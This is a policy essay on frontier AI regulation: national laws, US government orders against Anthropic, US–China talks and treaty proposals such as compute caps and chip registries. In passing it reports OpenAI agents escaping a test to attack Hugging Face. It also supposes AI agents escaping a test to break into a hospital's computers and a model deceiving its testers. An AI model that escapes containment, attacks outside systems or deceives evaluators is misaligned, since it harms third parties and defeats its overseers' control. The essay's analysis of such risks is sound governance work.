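The European Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, whereas California could ask for $1 million per violation. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act lasting a year would cost up to $365 million. The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, so by December it had held them for only four months. Developers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027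 to comply.

An Italian case shows that legal pressure on a frontier developer can work. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. Italy had no comparable company of its own, and it relied on an ordinary privacy law.

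This approach is limited because a company can stay out of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules, while its research in California continued. A developer that uses a new model only to speed up its own research, and never offers it in Europe, has very few obligations under EU law. If the most dangerous stage of AI development takes place inside the laboratory, the EU can do much less about it than California or the US federal government can.

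### Orders to a single company

Governments can sometimes restrict frontier models without passing a new law. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government used its export-control powers to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. By that description, a German engineer lost access whether she worked in Frankfurt or San Francisco. The European Union could have set conditions for selling the models to her, but it could not make the US government restore her access.

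In an earlier dispute, by contrast, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label designed for suppliers under the influence of foreign enemies. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

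So the American government can change a frontier developer's business within days. It did not use that power to slow AI development in either case. It used the export order to keep foreigners from a powerful model, and it punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions the company considered a matter of safety. Anyone who expects domestic regulation to solve the problem has to assume that the government is willing as well as able to solve it.

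In a commentary on the June draft of the federal bill, the Institute for Law & AI criticised the use of "legally questionable authorities" that nobody designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company". The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making its emergency orders the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The orders would require written findings and carry a right of appeal. An official who gave a different reason, such as export control, might still be able to use the older powers.

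### Disclosure and speed

None of the laws in force in California, the EU or China limits how fast a company may improve its models. These laws require companies to publish plans, test models, report incidents and, in China, pass an assessment before release. The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market, and the Chinese regulator can keep one off the Chinese market. But no legislature has set a maximum size for training runs or a minimum interval between models, and the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants is still a proposal.

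The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would come closest to letting a government slow AI development across the industry, since it covers development. However, it is meant for immediate danger and would lapse within months unless the danger remained imminent. A government could not use it to halve the pace of development across the industry for two years on the grounds that safety research had fallen behind.

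Other proposals would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was ready to protect the public. Crowell & Moring also describes a plan by Representative Ro Khanna to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place.

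The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore may not cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

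Disclosure could still make a slowdown easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rival firms can pace themselves only if each finds out quickly enough when another speeds up. Reports published with a finished model come too late. The information California collects about models in internal use comes earlier, but it goes to the state rather than to competitors. If Trahan's proposed audits of recursive self-improvement became law, the government would know more about the stage that matters most, and it could warn the other developers or act on what it learned.

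### Domestic rules first

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, drafted a federal law whose stated aims are all domestic. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is meant to make frontier developers more transparent and to strengthen the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as a way of governing AI. States would refrain from making their own precautionary AI rules during a three-year "national learning period".

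National law is an attractive place to start because an American court can make an American developer pay for the harm its model does in the United States, and this doesn't require China's agreement. A hospital that sued after a break-in would recover some of its costs from the company that could have prevented it, and transparency would help the hospital prove that the company was careless. Courts also learn from actual cases, whereas negotiators writing a treaty in 2026 would have to guess at the dangers of 2030.

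Lawsuits work less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Victims abroad would also find it harder to sue. The government would need to set rules for these cases in advance, and the objection is that it will not dare to if a rival country's companies might overtake its own.

That fear is common in Washington. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would bar state laws from acting against the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. When Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, their Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The administration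 also acted on its views, writing to the Utah Senate in February that a Republican's frontier AI bill, with the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

But in the full quotation Houchin blames "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", and she was promoting a federal law when she said it. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, she supported the FRONTIER Act in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, saying that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Within seven weeks she had used the same rivalry to argue against some rules and for others, which suggests that it did not decide her position.

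Legislators have also ignored the race argument many times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws during the supposed race. Industry argued against state laws largely on financial grounds. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that displacing them would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. This opposition looks more like the domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger described in climate policy than like fear of a foreign power.

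Fear of China might still lead legislators who happily vote for audits to reject a limit on training. The laws passed so far require safety frameworks and incident reports, which cost a company with billions in revenue almost nothing and give a Chinese rival no time to catch up. A state can therefore benefit from such rules whatever other states do. A limit on training would be different, because each month of it would use up part of the American lead. Legislators have not yet voted on such a limit, so their record doesn't show whether they would pass one.

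Even people who think a treaty will be necessary have good reason to support passing the less burdensome laws first. An American president could not credibly promise China to limit training runs that no American official could measure. A public register of developers, auditors with access to their records, and a legal power to stop a model would give the president a way to back such a promise.

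## What is left between states

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the government hired enough good inspectors and every American developer obeyed, problems could still arise in five ways. Chinese developers could catch up while the Americans slowed down. Someone abroad could publish a dangerous open-weight model. A foreign company could copy or steal an American one. A developer could train its models in a country without such a law. An American system could also harm people abroad, whom no American legislator represents. These risks differ greatly in size, and only some of them call for an agreement with China.

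### A rival that catches up

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, citing an estimate by Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. At their current pace, Chinese developers would catch up in 14 months if American developers slowed to half speed, and in seven months if the Americans stopped.

A country in the lead can therefore show some restraint without a treaty and stay ahead, but its lead will shrink. One year at half speed would cut the United States' lead from seven months to one. Two years, the longer of the slowdowns Amodei hoped for, would leave it five months behind.

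Chinese developers would probably advance more slowly if the Americans slowed down, but the calculation assumes they would keep the same pace. Following is easier than leading because a follower can read the leader's papers, train on its models' answers and skip experiments that the leader has shown to be a waste of money. With fewer American models to learn from, Chinese developers should take longer than 14 months to catch up, though nobody knows how much longer. The lead also differs between fields, so an average of seven months could mean a year in one dangerous skill and none in another.

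Catching up is also less of a problem if the Chinese government restrains its own developers. It has a selfish reason to do so, because a model that escaped control in Hangzhou would probably hurt China first.

### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible because people copy the files within hours. A user with some skill can then retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. An American law can forbid American developers to publish a dangerous model, but it cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing one and making it available worldwide.

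In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a closed American model could first break into a type of bank software in January, an open-weight model could probably do the same between May and August.

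Both figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models that developers keep private, regardless of country, so neither measures the gap between the United States and China. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish some too, and Chinese companies keep some models private. The figures are also hard to combine with the seven-month national lead. If the best open-weight model is Chinese, China can be no further behind than that model on the same test and date, so a four-month lag for open-weight models and a seven-month lag for China must come from different tests, dates or ways of averaging.

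The lag gives defenders time to prepare, and domestic law can do a lot to help them use it. If a developer has to test its model for dangerous skills and tell the government what it finds, the bank has four to seven months to repair its software before criminals get the same skill for free. Other dangers are harder to prepare for in that time. For example, four months is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

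### Copying and theft

A company can copy much of a model's skill without seeing its parameters by sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Engineers call this distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. This is one company's accusation against its competitors, and it doesn't show how much any copying helped them.

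Theft of the parameters themselves would be worse, because it would eliminate the thief's lag. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it needs the fourth or fifth to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Developers have worked on their security since then, but few outsiders can judge how much progress they have made.

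Theft is the route that a government can do most to block by itself. It can order developers to check who their customers are, limit suspicious use and protect their model files, and its intelligence agencies can help them. A thief also gets only one model, which soon starts to become outdated, and needs many chips to make much use of it. But a determined state will sometimes succeed, and no government has ever negotiated an end to espionage.

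### Training in another country

An American AI developer that rents a data centre in the Gulf is still an American company, so Congress can make it follow the same rules there as in Texas. To escape those rules, it would have to move its headquarters, much of its staff and probably its investors. Leakage through foreign data centres therefore seems less of a threat than the ease of renting chips abroad suggests.

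The harder case is a foreign company in a third country. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip Curbs*, the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that it would require licences from 19 November to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement was meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres there, and it exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

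Belfield worries about a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. One could appear quickly, since Finke notes that the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months. But a haven would need chips, and Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain for the best ones. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If their governments agree among themselves, they can cut off a haven's chip supply without China's agreement. Belfield thought, in 2024, that China was years or even decades from making such chips without foreign help. If that turns out to be wrong, the five governments lose much of their power to stop a haven this way.

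### Harm that lands abroad

A virus designed with an American model could start an outbreak in Lagos, and a fraudster can use the same model to write to pensioners in any language. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) use similar examples in *International Governance of Civilian AI* to argue that national regulation cannot be enough.

No one seems to have measured how much of the harm from AI crosses a border. Finke cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them the work of malicious actors, but that total doesn't show where the victims were. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so as a rough estimate, if the damage from American AI were spread in proportion to output, Americans would suffer 25 cents of every dollar. A precaution that cost American developers $30 million and prevented $100 million of damage worldwide would then be worthwhile for the world,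 but a government that counted only its own citizens' losses would refuse it, because it would save them just $25 million.

The same calculation gives a different result for a catastrophe. If a precaution costs $10 billion and prevents $10 trillion of expected damage, the American share of the benefit is 250 times the cost, so it would be worthwhile for the United States to act alone, as it was with CFCs. That leaves diplomats to deal with moderate harm that falls mostly on foreigners, precautions that would make a country lose its lead, and harm that governments intend, such as attacks on a rival's computers.

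### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have discussed AI since 2023, and most of what they have agreed is to go on discussing it.

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. That year each country also supported the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains their most specific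 promise about AI, and it doesn't require companies to do anything.

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, along with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce. The September meeting produced the most on AI. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and regular talks that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

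American officials disagreed about how hard to press China. According to an Associated Press report carried by HeadTopics, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in the week before the Shenzhen meeting that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on certain Nvidia chips. Chinese officials who heard this might reasonably be unsure which department's promises to believe.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A bilateral deal could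 suit both, since Trump rejected rules for the whole world and Xi asked for coordination between two countries.

It is doubtful that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety at their third summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they did, but the other accounts of the meeting do not mention such an agreement. These include the account in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that would have every reason to publicize one. The White House had not yet published its own account.

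The Straits Times expected the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told the paper that farm trade was a relatively easy subject and that success there could build trust for harder ones, such as AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought an unfinished tariff deal and changed politics in Washington might strain relations before that happened.

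### Why an incident channel starts at home

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has pointed out that the reporting channel between governments in the September agreement first needs national laws that oblige companies to report incidents, because a government can report only the incidents it knows about. His point applies to most of AI diplomacy.

If AI agents escaped from an American developer's test and broke into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, Chinese investigators who traced the attack to the United States would have to decide whether the American military was behind it. A call from Washington explaining the accident could prevent retaliation. But the developer would first have to notice what its agents had done, recognise that it was serious and tell the federal government.

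Washington and Moscow did not have this difficulty with their Cold War hotline, because each government owned its missiles and knew when it had launched one. AI incidents happen inside companies, and no federal law yet requires American developers to report them. California gives developers 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis, and their reports go to a state office rather than the federal government. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would be better, though two governments on the edge of a conflict might need an answer the same day. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model that deceives its testers without breaking into anything may not count as one.

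The channel needs a reporting law, but the law doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the channel honestly. A government may conceal an accident that is embarrassing or reveals a useful weapon. Each side would trust the channel more if it knew that the other's companies faced penalties for not reporting accidents and that several officials would see every report.

### Four plans that join treaties to national law

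Several researchers have designed agreements in which states make promises to each other and carry them out through national law. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that requires a pause only if testers find an unacceptable risk. Belfield would copy the institutions that govern nuclear energy. Finke assumes a limit on AI training and asks how it should end.

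| Plan | What states promise | What firms must do | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | To hold their firms to a common standard and restrict trade with countries that don't | Get licences for large models, for the firm itself and for big data centres | An international body audits each country's regulation |
| Scholefield and colleagues | To halt development of any model that poses an unacceptable risk | Open large models to government testers during training | Chip sales records, remote monitoring of data centres, inspections |
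| Belfield | To sell the best chips in quantity only to countries that follow agreed safeguards | Give notice of large training runs, protect them and pass tests before release | An international agency monitors firms and data centres, and a registry tracks chips |
| Finke | To cap the compute used in training for five years | Keep each training run under the cap | No set method; a cheat risks mainly its reputation |

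**Certifying countries.** Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether American and Chinese regulators had the laws and the ability to inspect companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of their airlines. This would protect secrets because foreign inspectors would not need to enter a leading developer's laboratories. A small country without its own experts could ask the organization to inspect its firms.

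If a country failed the audit, certified countries would ban imports of goods made with its AI and could refuse to sell it chips. To keep its own certificate, each country would have to write these bans into its law. Punishment would therefore be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Normally, each government hopes that another will take the trouble to punish a cheat. Trager, Kreps and Harack add, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start the scheme and let the trade rules draw in the rest.

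The trade ban would be hard to apply, because a customs officer can recognise a refrigerator that contains CFCs but can't tell which AI model helped to design an engine. It would also be painful to use against the countries that matter most, because few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China. Trager and colleagues accept that the strict version of the scheme might unravel if an important country left.

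Checks would also be weakest in the United States and China, where suspicion is strongest. Small countries would have outside inspectors, but the United States and China would inspect themselves, and outsiders would only confirm that they had the right tools. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who said that a lift would inspire less confidence if its sign said the owner of the house had inspected it.

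Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations for licensing a model, though they expected it to change over time. This is a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws, and it would have covered DeepSeek's V3, which those laws would have missed. But at the prices assumed earlier, a training run of that size costs less than $2 million. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that, so a regulator who wanted to be sure of covering every capable model would have to deal with many more organizations than the few leading firms.

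Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which the member countries' AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during training. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China.

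The condition makes the treaty easier to sign for a government that doubts the danger. If that government is right, no model will ever fail the test, and it will give up very little by signing. In the earlier example of a worried state and a confident one, the confident state gained nothing from a treaty that required both to stop, but each state can sign this treaty expecting to be proved right.

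The disagreement would return when a model came close to the line. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result. An American institute would have to declare the country's best model too dangerous, at a cost of billions of dollars, on evidence that its developer could dispute. Chinese and American officials would suspect each other's institutes of leniency. An institute may also be unable to get full access to foreign models, so each would have to accept the other's results.

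Scholefield and colleagues rank methods of detecting secret AI training by how practical they are. Customs and financial records rank first because they can show where chips have gone. Satellite and infrared images of data centres come second, and inspections third. Devices in the chips come last because they need more research and might mean replacing or altering hardware already in use.

**Institutions borrowed from nuclear energy.** Belfield's proposals start with national rules. Developers would notify their regulator and submit a risk assessment before a large training run, and might later need permission both to start the run and to release the model. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would turn the national rules into common safeguards and inspect firms and data centres directly. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency, because those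 that refused could not buy large numbers of the best chips. Belfield also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train the frontier models together.

Controlling the chips gives strong leverage because they go out of date. A country can use stockpiled uranium for years, but a developer with three-year-old chips falls behind. A registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the chip maker TSMC. An inspector could check whether a chip had moved by sending it a coded message and timing the response. If a chip was supposed to be in Europe but was in China, the response would take slightly too long, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

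Belfield thought the agency was more likely to start without China, because of American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at export controls. It would then deal with allies and compute havens but would not change the race with China. China could join later and regain access to chips, an option the export controls do not give it. The nuclear precedent was also slow. The IAEA began in 1957 but had no model agreement on inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the early 1970s. A delay of that length would be about two dozen times the American lead.

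**A cap with an end date.** Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the compute used to train any one model. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out what has to be true before the limit can safely rise. If the parties could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it, and that they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

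In Finke's plan, a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly buys enough chips to train at the limit. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a large data centre, so the members could restart before the outsider caught up. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

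Like the cap in Christoph's permit scheme, this one would loosen as training became more efficient. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a training run at the limit after five years would match one that used about 180 times as much computation when the treaty began. Finke accepts this, and expects better data and methods to keep improving models under the cap. Enforcement is the bigger gap. Finke deliberately assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, and that the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. A state that believed a secret training run would win it a lasting military advantage would consider that a minor penalty, so the plan needs the inspections proposed by Scholefield and colleagues or Belfield's chip registry to be credible.

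### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will sign anything of the kind in normal times. Besides the American reluctance already described, they argue that China cannot accept outside access to its developers' confidential model weights and training methods. That objection is strongest against treaties that open laboratories to foreigners, and weaker against the plan of Trager and colleagues, in which each country inspects its own laboratories.

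They expect a crisis to change what governments can accept. A highly visible disaster makes the danger of doing nothing obvious, concentrates power among a few officials and weakens groups that would normally block a decision. Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to new conventions on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. This opportunity is brief, so governments should prepare draft treaties, agreed limits and private lines of communication in advance. They present COVID-19 partly as a warning, because the world's response was disjointed, and they say that crises have not reliably produced good rules.

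Scholefield and colleagues partly agree. They want to prevent disasters but suspect that people may respond only to harm that has already happened, which is one reason they want companies to report incidents. Belfield is more hopeful and describes gradual progress, in which each national rule creates pressure to close loopholes elsewhere. The events of 2026 give each view some support. The presidents made some progress without a catastrophe by agreeing on a dialogue and an incident channel. But they did so two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither president accepted any limits on their country's developers.

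A worse possibility is that a disaster showing how powerful AI had become would persuade each government that it must not be the one without it. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms of a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and both countries built thousands of bombs. Their first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963. Chernobyl was different because no country could gain from a reactor explosion. An AI crisis is more likely to bring agreement if it looks like an accident that could have happened to either side than if it looks like the successful use of a weapon.

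Even after Chernobyl, governments agreed much sooner on warning each other than on how to run their reactors. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, while a general convention on reactor safety took until 1994. The notification convention responded to a specific grievance, that Moscow had said nothing for two days, until monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. After an AI accident, a neighbouring state may have nothing like fallout to detect and would depend on the incident channel.
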